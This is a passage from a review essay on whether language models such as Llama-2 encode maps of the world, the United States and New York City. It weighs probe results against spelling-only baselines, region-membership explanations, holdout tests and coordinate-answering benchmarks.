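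Both studies cover regions and whole countries, and De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero leave open which scales the model encodes. Moran's *I* could help answer this for a city. Calculating it for pairs of sites 1 km apart, then 2 km, 5 km and so on, would show the distance at which hidden states stop being similar. That distance would estimate resolution in kilometres without depending on a probe. The prompts would have to leave out the borough, and the analysis would have to allow for neighbouring sites that share words in their names.

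## How much of each score can the spelling of the names explain?

Shared words in the names may also account for part of a probe's score, because a formula fitted without any language model can place names containing "Bronx" in the north of New York City. Garg measured how large that part could be by predicting the coordinates in all three of Gurnee and Tegmark's lists from spelling alone.

### Predicting coordinates from letters

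Garg counted how often each run of two, three or four consecutive characters occurs in each name. "Bronx" contains nine such runs: Br, ro, on, nx, Bro, ron, onx, Bron and ronx. Each name becomes a long row of counts, almost all zero.

Garg then trained several predictors on these counts, using the same training places as the original probes. One was ridge regression, the method used for the original probes. The others were a small neural network and gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. For each list, Garg used part of the training data to choose the best predictor, then scored it once on the original test places to get an R², which is the spelling floor.

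The floor, which is the score from the letters of the names alone, is 0.61 for the world (95% interval 0.59 to 0.62), 0.46 for the United States (0.44 to 0.48) and 0.33 for New York City (0.29 to 0.37). That is two-thirds of Llama-2-70B's score for the world, just over half for the United States and more than nine-tenths for New York City.

Garg uses "floor" to mean a threshold for evidence. The word is slightly misleading, because a probe can score below it. A probe that scores at or below the floor doesn't, by itself, show that the hidden state contains any information about location beyond what the spelling of the name provides.

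The counts nearly always identify a name uniquely, so in principle they hold as much information as the name does. But the spelling predictor can learn geography only from the training places, about 16,000 of them in New York, while the hidden states come from a model already trained on about two trillion tokens of text. The gap between the floor and the probe's score is an estimate of what that training adds.

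### What the letters give away

At world scale, the spelling of a name indicates its language. *A Stochastic Analysis of the Linguistic Provenance of English Place Names* (2023) compares place names in England with those in ten other European countries, using only their first four and last four letters. A name ending in "ton" is very probably English. In the world list, rewritten names such as "Iowa's Dallas County" still contain the state, and the counts are the same wherever in the name it appears. The list's many British railway stations would provide another cue if their names include the word "station".

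Barenholtz's rerun gives a rough check on the world floor, since the averaged embeddings of a name's fragments scored only slightly lower.

In the United States, neighbouring places often take their names from the same older languages. *An empirical study on the names of points of interest* (2018) gives Wauwatosa in Wisconsin, Wawatasso in Minnesota and Wahwahtaysee in Michigan as examples. Ignoring case, all three contain "wa" twice, and the first two share "wat".

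Language is less useful inside a single city, where schools and churches in every borough draw on much the same stock of names. Garg points instead to borough names and numbers. The names below are invented to show how this could work:

| Invented name | Useful sequences | Likely prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Bronx Hill Clinic | onx, ronx | The north of the city |
| South Brooklyn Chapel | kly, klyn | The south of the city |
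| West 133rd Street Garden | 133r, 33rd | Upper Manhattan |
| Holy Lantern Church | Nothing obvious | Near the average location |

"Bronx" and "Brooklyn" both contain "Bro", so that sequence is little help in identifying a site's borough. "Ronx" is far more useful. Because the Bronx is the northernmost borough, ridge regression will give "ronx" a positive weight for latitude, which will shift the predicted location of any test site with "Bronx" in its name north.

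Numbers in place names help predict location because Manhattan's street numbers rise from south to north. West 133rd Street is roughly 10 km north of West 13th Street, and four characters are enough to tell them apart ("133r" and "13th"). The cue is imperfect because Brooklyn and Queens also have numbered streets. Street names without numbers can help too. If the training data include another site on Borden Avenue, a spelling predictor can place the Borden Avenue Bridge near it from the shared street name alone.

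Garg offers borough names and numbers only as a plausible explanation and doesn't list the sequences that contributed most to the predictions. A comparison with the release dates of songs, films and books gives this explanation some support. The release-date split keeps all of a creator's works together, and its spelling floor is only 0.16, possibly because cues learned from one creator's titles don't carry over to another's. The New York split also keeps the names in each complex together, but its floor is twice as high, so names in different complexes must share a good deal of useful spelling.

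### The share of the headroom

A lead of 0.1 over the floor means more when the floor is already high, because less remains to explain. Garg therefore divides the lead by the headroom, the distance from the floor to the ceiling:

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

The ceiling is the highest R² that any predictor could reach from the full input. Garg could calculate it exactly in simulations, but not for place names, and so set it to 1. For Llama-2-70B, this gives

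$$U_{\text{world}} = \frac{0.911 - 0.61}{1 - 0.61} = 0.77, \qquad U_{\text{New York}} = \frac{0.359 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} = 0.04$$

The 70B probe explains about three-quarters of what spelling leaves unexplained for the world, and 4% for New York. The 7B probe's score for New York is negative because it predicts location less accurately than spelling alone does.

| List | Floor | 7B probe | 70B probe | Normalised, 7B | Normalised, 70B |
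|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |

For the 70B model, normalising removes most of the drop in score from the world to the United States. The raw US score is lower, but so is the floor set by the spelling predictor, and the probe adds about as much in relative terms. The 70B probe's typical error is about half the spelling predictor's on both lists.

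New York looks worse after normalising. If the sites have a spread of 8 km along each axis, as assumed earlier, the typical error is 6.5 km for the spelling predictor and 6.4 km for the 70B probe. Weaker spelling cues cannot explain why the New York score is so low, because the floor falls by only 0.13 from the United States to New York, while the 70B probe's score falls by 0.50.

Garg concludes that the published New York scores can't show whether a model has encoded a map of the city or only cues in the names, and sees the same pattern in the borough holdout, where the probes did only slightly better than chance. This also weakens Gurnee and Tegmark's suggestion about larger models and city maps, since a larger model might just encode those cues better.

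Larger models have longer hidden states, which give the probe more weights to fit. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* rules out these extra weights as the explanation for the advantage of large models, at least at world scale. Joining each hidden state to a copy of itself also gives the probe more weights, but it made the probes slightly worse. However, a copy adds no information, whereas the longer hidden state of a larger model has room for more, including information about spelling.

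### How a probe can fall below the floor

A probe on Llama-2-7B's hidden state does worse than a predictor given only short runs of characters from the name, even though the model receives the whole name. This is possible because the hidden state is computed from the name and need not preserve the information that would help a probe find the site.

The model learned to predict the next token, which rarely requires retaining exact spelling. Information about a borough or street number early in a long name could fade by the last token, as information about individual tokens did in experiments by Feucht and colleagues.

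The ridge penalty can make this worse. It shrinks the probe's predictions most along directions in which the hidden states vary little, so a weak signal for "Bronx" may have almost no effect, whereas "ronx" has its own column in the letter counts. The comparison also favours the spelling predictor because it is the best of several linear and nonlinear methods, while the published probes are all linear.

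A low score can also mean that the probe was trained to predict the wrong quantity. Garg shows this with Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, where placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs to the other colour. The floor came from a predictor that used who had placed each disc but ignored the flips. It labelled squares as black, white or empty with 80% accuracy, while a linear probe of the model reached only 74%. But when the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, a linear probe reached 99%, against a floor of 81%. The model did represent the flipped discs, but in a form that the black-and-white probe couldn't use.

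In principle, a language model could likewise have a map of New York that the linear probe misses, but the nonlinear probe scored lower, so it provides no evidence of one.

### How far the argument holds

A ceiling of 1 is too high. If two churches in different boroughs have the same name, no predictor working from the name can place both correctly. The high ceiling makes the positive normalised scores too low, but this hardly matters for New York. The 70B model's lead over the floor is so small that even a ceiling of 0.7 would raise its score only from 0.04 to 0.08.

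The choice of spelling predictor matters more, because a stronger one would raise the floor. Garg's predictors use sequences of at most four characters, and the ones for place names don't count whole words, though those for other datasets do. Counting whole words or longer sequences might well raise the floor for New York above 0.36, which would put the 70B model below it too.

Restricting the spelling predictor to linear methods, to match the probes, could lower the floor instead. Garg doesn't report a linear-only floor for places. For the black-and-white Othello labels, the linear-only floor was 0.76, compared with 0.80 for the best method. Those are accuracies rather than R², but lowering the New York floor by the same 0.04 would more than double the 70B model's lead over it.

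Sampling error also leaves some room. Across the 95% interval for the New York floor, the 70B model's normalised score runs from about −0.02 to 0.10. The 7B model's stays negative throughout. (A site-by-site comparison of the two predictors' errors would be more precise, since both face the same test sites.)

The biggest gap in the argument is that similar scores can come from different information. Suppose the letters mainly help predict the locations of sites with street numbers in their names, while the hidden states mainly help predict those of famous landmarks. Each could explain about a third of the variation, and both together about two-thirds. The hidden states would then contain much information that the letters don't, even though the normalised score for the hidden states alone would be close to zero.

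Comparing a predictor trained on both the letters and the hidden states with one trained on the letters alone shows how much the hidden states add. Garg proves that, with ideal predictors and unlimited data, the original normalised score can understate this contribution but not overstate it. In Othello, the combined test agreed with the original one. Adding the hidden state changed accuracy by −0.001 for the black-and-white labels and by 0.18 for "mine" and "theirs". Garg doesn't report the combined test for place names, although the rerun of the 7B probe on New York would have produced the hidden states needed for it.

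So a score at the floor leaves open whether the model has a city map. Garg makes the same point about probes that estimate a user's age, gender, education and social status from a conversation. The wording of the conversation alone predicts these traits almost as well as the probes do, so Garg concludes that the published accuracies can't establish whether the model represents its users.

There are other reasons for caution. Garg, an independent researcher, is the sole author of the October 2026 preprint, and used AI coding agents for some of the analysis but checked their output. No published reply or independent check seems to exist yet. The probe scores all come from Llama-2, but the floor depends only on the names, the coordinates and the split, so it applies equally to a newer model. A current model that scored 0.6 on New York would be well above the floor.

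### Tests that spelling can't pass

Earlier controls on place names didn't isolate spelling. The shuffled coordinates that Liétard and colleagues used as a baseline show how well a probe can do by memorising. But shuffling breaks every link between a name and its location, including spelling. If a probe does better on the real coordinates because English towns often end in "ton", the improvement looks like geographic knowledge under this control.

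A harder test would use names whose spelling suggests the wrong location. *Structured but Silent* (2026) takes this approach to test something else, whether a model's hidden states reveal which capabilities a request calls for. It compares probes of Llama 3.1 8B with predictors that use only the text, on 220 requests with misleading wording. The probes got all three labels right 60% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for the text predictors.

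New York has suitable names for a test like this. Manhattan Beach is on the southern shore of Brooklyn, and the Brooklyn Bridge–City Hall subway station is in Manhattan, so a spelling predictor would tend to put each in the wrong borough. If a probe placed many such sites correctly, that would be much better evidence that the model has a map of the city than a score of 0.36 on the full list. A simpler first step would be to remove every name that contains a borough or a number, then recalculate both the floor and the probe's score.

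## Do the probes recover a map, or only membership in countries, states and boroughs?

Even a probe that predicts locations clearly better than the spelling of the names allows may not be recovering a map, as Gurnee and Tegmark point out. Suppose a hidden state contains no coordinates, only a marker for each country that is on only for places in that country. A linear probe can give Norway's marker weights equal to Norway's average latitude and longitude, and do the same for every other country. It then puts every Norwegian town at the centre of Norway. The predictions would look like a rough world map, but the model would have supplied only each place's country, and the probe would have learned where the countries are from the coordinates in its training data.

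### How much membership alone can explain

An example with two regions on a line shows how high a probe can score when it can tell only which region a place is in. Each region has two places, one on each side of its centre and 1 unit away from it.

| Distance between centres | True positions | Predictions | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −6, −4, 4, 6 | −5, −5, 5, 5 | 25/26 = 0.96 |
| 2 | −2, 0, 0, 2 | −1, −1, 1, 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 |

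Every prediction misses by exactly 1 unit in both cases, and only the spread of the places changes. With centres a distance *D* apart and places a distance *s* to either side of them,

$$R^2 = \frac{(D/2)^2}{(D/2)^2 + s^2}$$

so the same knowledge scores lower where regions lie close together for their size.

Barenholtz did the equivalent calculation for the world list. Predicting each test place's location as the average training coordinates of its true country gives an R² of 0.96, higher than any of the Llama-2 probes. These predictions use no information about a place except its country, yet their errors are only about 60% as large as those of the Llama-2-7B probe.

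No one seems to have published the same figure for states or boroughs, but we can make rough estimates. Most American states are a few hundred kilometres across, in a country about 4,500 km wide, so knowing the state would probably give an R² above 0.9. For New York, suppose again that the sites have a spread of 8 km along each axis, and that a typical site is 4 km from the average position for its borough. Knowing the borough would then give an R² of 1 − 4²/8² = 0.75.

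Predicting location from the correct country, state or borough alone would therefore score higher than the 70B probe on all three lists, by far the most in New York. Because the boroughs are close together, the score available from membership falls from 0.96 for the world to about 0.75 for New York, but the probe's score falls much further, from 0.91 to 0.36.

A probe could match the observed R² by recovering the region for only some places. If it predicted the average location for the rest, its R² would be roughly the share of places whose region it recovered times the R² for perfect membership. To match the 70B probe, it would have to recover the country for about 95% of the world list, but the borough for only about half of the New York list. Names that mention a borough or a numbered street could account for a good part of that half. If the probes recover only membership, we need to explain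 why, for New York, even the borough so often can't be recovered from the hidden states.

### Order within countries

The world probe recovers a little more than country membership. Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predicted and the true coordinates, then correlated what was left. A probe that reads only the country would score 0 on this test. The probe on Llama-2-7B scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, both weak but reliably above zero.

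These differences within countries don't improve the overall score. When Barenholtz replaced each prediction with the average prediction for the place's true country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Most of the variation in the predictions within a country was evidently noise.

Barenholtz also tried removing country information from the hidden states. He fitted a linear map from country labels to hidden states, subtracted its predictions, and trained a new probe on the remainder. The new probe's R² was 0.01 or less, but it ordered places within countries better than the original had, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. This is probably because the original probe's weights mostly serve to distinguish countries, and its errors in placing countries hide the smaller differences within them. Word associations explain part of the remaining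 order, since the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39 after he also removed what averaged word vectors could predict.

A correlation of 0.55 means that the new probe could explain at most about 30% of the variation in latitude within countries. That looks close to the 7B model's score of 0.22 within New York, but a probe trained only on the US list scores 0.80, so much better results are possible within one country. Barenholtz's test uses the same pair of directions for every country, whereas the US probe can be fitted to each state's location. Markers for states and provinces would explain both results, even if the models had no map.

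No one appears to have published the same analysis for New York, which would subtract borough averages and check whether any order remains. It would need only the public data and the 7B model's hidden states.

### Leaving out whole regions

Gurnee and Tegmark tested the membership objection with a block holdout. They trained a probe on all places except those in one country, state or borough, used it to predict where the excluded places were, and repeated this for each region. If hidden states contained only a separate marker for each region, the excluded region's marker would never appear in training, so the probe would have no basis for locating its places.

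The table gives proximity errors for Llama-2-70B, averaged over regions. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of the probe's improvement over chance (an error of 0.5) that remains when the probe is trained without the region.

| List | Region | Error when trained on it | Error when held out | Lead kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 78% |
| United States | State | 0.121 | 0.188 | 82% |
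| New York City | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 28% |

The probe keeps about four-fifths of its lead for countries and states, but loses most of it for boroughs. Probes on the smaller models keep even less in New York, about 17% for the 13B model and 16% for the 7B. Garg sees this result as consistent with probes that rely on cues in the names.

Chance is also easy to beat here. A probe that put every missing place at the average location would do it, because the middle of a map is closer to most places than a random point is. If places follow a bell curve and the other predictions are as bunched together as the R² scores imply, that guess would score about 0.29 for the world and the United States and 0.36 for New York. The 70B probe clearly beats the guess for the world and the United States but does worse than it for New York. These figures are rough, because they assume that each comparison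 covers the whole list and ignore that the average location shifts away from a missing borough, which would raise the New York figure somewhat. Still, the probe may have extracted nothing useful about the location of sites in a borough it had not seen.

The New York test is harder than the other two, however. Leaving out one of the five boroughs removes a fifth of the city on average, while a country is usually a small part of the list. Most boroughs also lie at an edge of the map, whereas a country often has neighbours on several sides that stay in training. The dates show how much neighbours help. A century usually has another on each side, and when Gurnee and Tegmark left out one century of historical figures, the 70B model's error rose only from 0.115 to 0.119.

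Barenholtz left out one of five continents at a time from the world list, which removes a share of the map closer to a borough's share of New York. The Llama-2-7B probe failed, with an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. When the Americas were left out, its median error in longitude was 152°, about the difference between Chicago and Pakistan. The poor results for missing boroughs may therefore be due as much to losing a fifth of the map as to anything particular to cities. A fairer comparison would leave out single neighbourhoods in New York.

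*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* comes closest to a second block holdout within a city. It withheld parts of Los Angeles and London while tuning models to describe locations. In the withheld areas, the models wrote better descriptions when given each location as a continuous code of 144 numbers than when given its coordinates as text. For locations in the training data, text coordinates worked best. Because these models get the location as an input, the experiment tests how well they can learn to use coordinates, not whether they had already learned any from ordinary text.

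### Right direction, wrong place

According to Gurnee and Tegmark, plots of the missing countries and states show that the probe gets a region's relative position right, as measured by the angle between its true and predicted centres, but not its absolute position. The averages don't show this difference. They take it as weak evidence that the model has coordinates of its own, and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude. Without training places from a region, the probe can't calibrate the conversion there.

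Separate country markers couldn't produce this pattern, but broader markers could. If the hidden states also mark places as European, a probe trained without Portugal would still learn to move European places towards the centre of Europe, so Lisbon might land near Germany. That is the right direction from the world's average location but the wrong country. A marker for the Mediterranean would bring Lisbon closer to its true position, and a marker for places where people speak Portuguese might move it towards Brazil. Gurnee and Tegmark accept that a hierarchy of such features could explain their results. The hierarchy would also fit the continent test, because a probe trained without any European places never learns where to put them.

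Chen and colleagues found another sign that countries share features. They compared distances between the hidden states of 100 countries with distances on the ground, and the average rank correlation was about 0.2. If each country had only its own independent marker, every pair would be about equally far apart in the hidden states, so there would be little correlation. Chen and colleagues describe the result as not very robust, and either shared regional markers or a real map could produce it.

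### Other checks on the probe

Gurnee and Tegmark also worried that a probe might combine one direction for the latitude of cities with an unrelated one for the latitude of lakes. To check, they trained probes without any places of one type, then used them to predict the locations of those places. They left out only types that make up a minority of a list, so they never left out the populated places that dominate the world list. For Llama-2-70B, the proximity error rose from 0.113 to 0.147 for the world, from 0.173 to 0.203 for the United States, and from 0.266 to 0.322 for New York.

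The directions therefore mostly carry over from one type of place to another, even in New York. This is good evidence against separate maps for lakes and cities, but it doesn't answer the membership objection, because a marker for France would apply equally to French lakes and French cities. In New York, the probe performs much better on a type of site left out of its training data than on a borough left out, as one would expect if schools and churches in a borough share cues such as street names.

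The principal-component test has a similar limitation. The first several components mainly separated types of place, while the first dozen or so were enough to put places in roughly the right order. Gurnee and Tegmark regard that ordering as evidence that the model represents space explicitly. But Barenholtz found that country labels could predict a fifth to a quarter of all the variation in the hidden states. Country membership is therefore prominent enough to appear among the top components, and putting countries in the right order is enough for a high rank correlation.

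### A mesh that becomes finer with scale

Gurnee and Tegmark's own guess lies somewhere between membership and a smooth map. They conjecture that models store locations as a hierarchical mesh, a set of reference points at several levels of detail. The hidden state of a place would be a blend of its nearest reference points at each level:

$$h \approx \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} a_{\ell i}\, b_{\ell i}$$

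Here *b* is the direction for reference point *i* at level *ℓ*, and *a* is the weight of that direction in the place's representation. The levels might be continents, countries, cities and neighbourhoods.

In a mesh, each *a* can take values between 0 and 1, not just 0 or 1 as with membership, so a probe can locate places between the reference points. Suppose two reference points lie at 0 km and 10 km along a road, and a school lies at 4 km. If the hidden state for the school contains 0.6 of the first point's direction and 0.4 of the second's, a probe that has learned both points' positions places the school at 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 km. A probe that reads only membership would place it at the first point.

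Gurnee and Tegmark expect larger models to add more reference points and finer levels, "e.g. neighborhoods in cities", and to match names to the mesh more accurately. Under this conjecture, a model could misplace a New York school either because it has no reference points for neighbourhoods or because it has them but fails to match the school to the right ones.

No experiment has tested the mesh directly. Larger models score higher on New York, but the 70B model's lead over what the spelling of the names alone can predict is too small to establish that it has an extra level. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* compares many model sizes, but only on the world list, where a higher score could come from identifying more countries correctly. Barenholtz found order within countries, so hidden states contain some information below the country level, but provinces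 could explain that order as well as a mesh could.

Gurnee and Tegmark suggested using sparse autoencoders to look for the model's own coordinates. De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero later trained one and found a feature for southern Italy, which could equally be a regional reference point or a membership marker. To tell which, one would check whether the feature fades gradually towards the north or stops at a boundary.

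Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that geometric patterns such as readable coordinates arise when the distance between two things affects how often their names appear together. If so, locations could instead form a continuous surface in the hidden states, with no special reference points.

### Do models use these directions?

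A map matters more if it affects what the model writes than if only a probe can decode it. Gurnee and Tegmark found some evidence of such an effect by setting space neurons to zero. The activity of these neurons tracks the true location of places of every type tested, although no one trained them to predict coordinates.

In the worst case, the loss on a single prediction rose by 2.1, so the model gave the correct token about an eighth of its original probability (assuming the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual). But the neuron that mattered most for climate codes might encode latitude, or just whether a place is in the tropics. The neuron that mattered for the word "Europe" looks more like a marker for Europe than a coordinate.

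Gurnee and Tegmark also held the activity of one time neuron at different values while Llama-2-7B completed a sentence about when a famous song, film or book appeared, and the predicted decade changed. They report no similar experiment in which a space neuron changes where the model places something.

Chen and colleagues edited hidden states to move places, such as Tokyo towards Buenos Aires. Random edits left their country classifier just as accurate, so the direction of the edit matters. Moving Tokyo raised the scores for Brazil as well as Argentina and lowered them for China as well as Japan. Coordinates would explain why the neighbouring countries' scores changed too, but so would markers of country membership. If the probe's directions are weighted sums of these markers, moving a hidden state south and west strengthens the markers of many southern and western countries at once.

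Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, measured the effect on the numbers a model gives in its answers. They asked Llama-2-13B about six properties, including latitude and longitude, for 1,000 well-known people or places each, and looked for directions in the hidden states that predicted the model's answers, whether or not these were correct. Between two and six dimensions held nearly all of the information that a linear method could recover about each property. (This doesn't rule out membership, since a weighted sum of country markers is also a single direction.)

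They then shifted the hidden states of 100 new examples along each direction in 80 steps and recorded the answers. In their example, the model correctly gives the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year as 1902. Shifting his hidden state one way along the strongest direction changed the answer to 1929, then 1932, then 1941. Shifting it the other way gave 1887 at first, but later 1619 and then 1888, so the answers don't always move steadily. For places, this method comes closest to testing whether a model uses coordinates, because the model's answer is a number rather than a country.

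De Sabbata and colleagues used activation patching to study relative location, with 249 British towns and cities of more than 50,000 people. The strongest effect came from replacing first-layer activations at the end of the stated number, such as "hundred" in "two hundred miles". They attribute this to disrupting how the model processes the number. The prompt also ends before naming the second city, so the experiment tests how the model processes a distance more than where it places the town.

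| Study | Model | Change to the model | What the outcome concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and Tegmark | Llama-2-7B | Setting a space neuron to zero | Mostly climate codes and the word "Europe" |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-Neo, DeBERTa-v2 | Moving a city's hidden state along the probe's directions | The city's country |
| Heinzerling and Inui | Llama-2-13B | Shifting a hidden state along directions for latitude or longitude | Coordinates of well-known places worldwide |
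| De Sabbata and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Replacing activations for a stated distance with those for "near" | Distances of 5 to 1,000 miles between British cities |

None of these experiments tested locations within a city. The last one included distances as short as 5 miles, which would fit inside New York, but these were distances between towns, and the effect was generally weaker for short distances. Information that a probe can read may also have little influence on a model's answers. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that spatial information in the middle layers could affect answers to abstract puzzles about position and movement, but contributed only weakly to the final predictions.

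The finest-grained evidence that models use location therefore concerns countries and the coordinates of famous places, apart from work on a transformer trained directly on a city's streets. Heinzerling and Inui's method could extend this evidence to New York. A researcher would look for a direction that predicts latitude within the city, shift the hidden state of a Brooklyn school along it, and check whether the model now places the school in the Bronx. The test would only work for schools that the model can already place in the right borough.

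## Do models' answers also lose precision at finer scales?

We can also find out where a model places something by asking it. A probe reads one token at one layer, whereas an answer depends on all the model's computation up to the last digit it writes. Asking also works for commercial models whose hidden states aren't public, so this evidence covers much newer models than Llama-2.

### From country to city

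*GPSBench* contains 57,800 questions in 17 tasks, some of which require only calculation, such as finding the distance between two points. It tests 14 models without tools, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and several sizes of Qwen3. In the task closest to the probes, the model gets a pair of coordinates and must name the city there. The cities come from GeoNames, a public database, and all have more than 15,000 people.

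| Level | Average, exact coordinates | Average, coordinates shifted by 10 m to 1 km | Weakest and strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 81% | 79–82% | 59% and 97% |
| Province or state | 46% | 46–52% | 26% and 73% |
| City | 7% | 6–9% | 1% and 23% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at every level. (The paper gives two city scores for GPT-5.1, 2.5% and 12.9%, apparently because one table swaps it with GPT-5-mini. The results with shifted coordinates support the higher figure.)

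Wrong answers are often larger cities nearby. Given the coordinates of Emure-Ekiti in Nigeria, GPT-4.1 named Akure, a state capital about 35 km away. Of the answers that missed the city, 80% still had the right country.

Models also seem to use a city's country as a shortcut for judging its location. They tended to place Toronto north of Portland, Oregon, because Canada is north of the United States, although Portland is nearly two degrees further north. GPT-4.1 answered seven of ten questions like this correctly, and all ten when the prompt included the coordinates. Ten questions is a very small sample, but a model that relied on country membership would be expected to make this mistake.

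### Have models memorised the coordinates?

The shifted coordinates test whether models recognise exact strings of digits. Moving a point by 10 m changes the fourth decimal place, so a model that had only memorised the original string would fail. Accuracy barely changed, even with typical shifts of 1 km. The small differences probably come from the places themselves, since each level of noise used a different set of about 567. For example, accuracy at naming the province was 5 points higher with shifts of 10 m, though the shifts themselves can't have helped.

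*GPSBench* concludes that the models have general geographic knowledge rather than memorised coordinates. The test makes it unlikely that the models rely on memorised exact coordinates, but they could still rely on rounded ones. A tenth of a degree of latitude is about 11 km, so moving a point by 1 km usually leaves its latitude unchanged when rounded to one decimal place. The shifts were also too small to show how far a point has to move before the answers get worse. Shifts of 10, 50 and 100 km would have tested this.

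In a second test, models received a city's name and one of its coordinates and had to give the other. On average, they came within 0.1° only 8.3% of the time, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so 12.4% of the time. Some names were ambiguous (one question concerned a San Diego at 10° north), but the low scores are still strong evidence that the models haven't memorised the database.

If the errors follow a bell curve, a model that gets 8.3% of answers within 0.1° has a typical error of roughly 1°, or about 100 km. GeoNames lists 32,709 cities of this size, about one for every 4,100 km² of land outside Antarctica. A circle with a radius of 100 km therefore contains seven or eight of them on average, and many more in crowded regions. A model with that error would usually name the right country, often the right province, but rarely the right city.

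A typical error of about 100 km at every scale could explain all three scores, because the targets get smaller. The drop from 81% to 7% therefore doesn't show that models contain less information about finer scales in relative terms.

*Towards Spatio-Temporal Intelligence Systems in Urban Space* (2026), a survey of AI for cities, cites the benchmark when it says that models' built-in knowledge is insufficient for detailed analysis at city scale. That may be true, but the benchmark only tests whether models can identify which city a point is in, not where in the city it is.

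### A map made of yes-or-no answers

An informal experiment from August 2025 used models' answers to draw world maps. For each point on a grid, the prompt gave a latitude and longitude and told the model to reply only "Land" or "Water". The experimenter compared the probabilities the model gave to the two words where possible, and otherwise asked the same question several times. Most maps had a point every 2°, or 16,200 points in total.

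In the Qwen 2.5 family, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, answered "Land" almost everywhere. The next model up showed little more than a tendency to answer "Land" in the north-east of the map. At 7 billion parameters, the Americas and Oceania appeared separate from Eurasia. In larger models, Africa and South America became recognisable and the coastlines sharpened. The map from the smallest version of GPT-4.1 lacked most of the detail in the full model's map.

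Map quality depended on more than model size. A version of Qwen tuned for programming produced a worse map than the general model it came from, and Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, did worse than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. These are judgements by eye, because the experimenter chose not to score the maps.

The experimenter argued that the smaller models compress geography. The coordinates of towns appear in text far more often than those of empty land, so a model that had memorised a list should produce spots of land around populated places. Instead, the small models produced large, smooth ovals. The experimenter took this as a sign that the models have some internal representation of geographical distance.

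The smoothness suggests that the models fill in between the points they have seen, but they could do this by treating 14° and 15° as similar numbers, without representing distances on the Earth. One map had a cross at points where the latitude and longitude were the same number, which must come from the digits rather than the geography. The training text also contains large tables of coordinates, and a small model trained on such tables could compress them into ovals too.

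The maps may also understate what models know, since even someone who can sketch the continents from memory might struggle to say what lies at 15° south, 40° west. A 2° grid also can't show precision within a city. Its points are 222 km apart from north to south, so all of New York City fits between two of them.

### Asking for coordinates

A more direct test gives the name of a place and asks for its latitude and longitude. Bhandari, Anastasopoulos and Pfoser (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?*, did this with the 3,527 cities that Liétard and colleagues had used for their probes. The results for LLaMA-13B, a predecessor of Llama-2, depended heavily on how they asked:

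| Wording | Examples in the prompt | Cities with a usable answer | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Geo-coordinates" | None | 89% | 864 km |
| "Geo-coordinates" | Three | 99% | 1,069 km |
| "Latitude and longitude" | None | 31% | 386 km |
| "Latitude and longitude" | Three | 99% | 1,634 km |

The best average error, 386 km, leaves out more than two-thirds of the cities. Bhandari and colleagues suspect that the model tends not to give coordinates it never saw in training, and that examples lead it to guess. An average error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of places it covers.

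Later models do much better over a smaller area. In *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, Decoupes and Guille (2026) asked 29 open models for the coordinates of the 1,000 most populous municipalities in France. The best model, the 24-billion-parameter base version of Mistral Small, missed by an average of 87 km in a country about 1,000 km across.

Some of the errors had little to do with geography. Several Mistral and Llama models left out the minus sign for longitudes west of Greenwich, which reflected western France across the meridian. This mistake would place La Rochelle, at 1.15° west, about 180 km too far east, and Brest, near the tip of Brittany, more than 650 km too far east. Decoupes and Guille drew an outline of France by connecting the predicted positions of cities along its border, and these reflections badly distorted the outline for one of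 the 7-billion-parameter models.

Abbasi and colleagues tested the reverse direction for Austria. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash which of the nine federal states contained each of 840 points on a 10 km grid. GPT-4o was right 81% of the time and Gemini 86%, compared with 23% for always naming the largest state. GPT-4o correctly placed every point in Tyrol but fewer than half of those in neighbouring Salzburg, and about a quarter of the points it assigned to Tyrol were in other states.

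These scores are far above the 46–52% for provinces worldwide in *GPSBench*, but the Austrian question is easier because it names the country, which leaves only nine options. The same two models misplaced a monument in Innsbruck by only about 300 m, so a single error in kilometres can't summarise how accurately they locate places in Austria.

### Why answers and probes disagree

A model's hidden states can contain a location that the model fails to give in its answer. In the French study, base models with fewer than 7 billion parameters gave too few usable coordinates to score. Decoupes and Guille therefore fitted ridge probes to the last layer, training on 100 cities and testing on the other 900. The probes recovered geographic information even from small models that couldn't answer the question.

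However, the probe has an unfair advantage in such comparisons. It is fitted to the coordinates of French cities, so its predictions start near the middle of France, and it always returns two numbers with the right signs. When a probe is more accurate than the model's answer, either the answer left out information the model contained or the probe supplied part of the location itself, as it can with country markers.

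Answers can also be more precise than probes. A model writes coordinates a few digits at a time and does more processing after each token. At the end of a place's name, where the probe reads, the model may need only enough information to start the answer, and it could retrieve the remaining digits later. It may also have memorised a famous landmark's coordinates as text, in a form that a probe wouldn't capture because it applies the same weighted sum to every place. A model that reasons before answering can work in steps, from a church to its street and then to a location.

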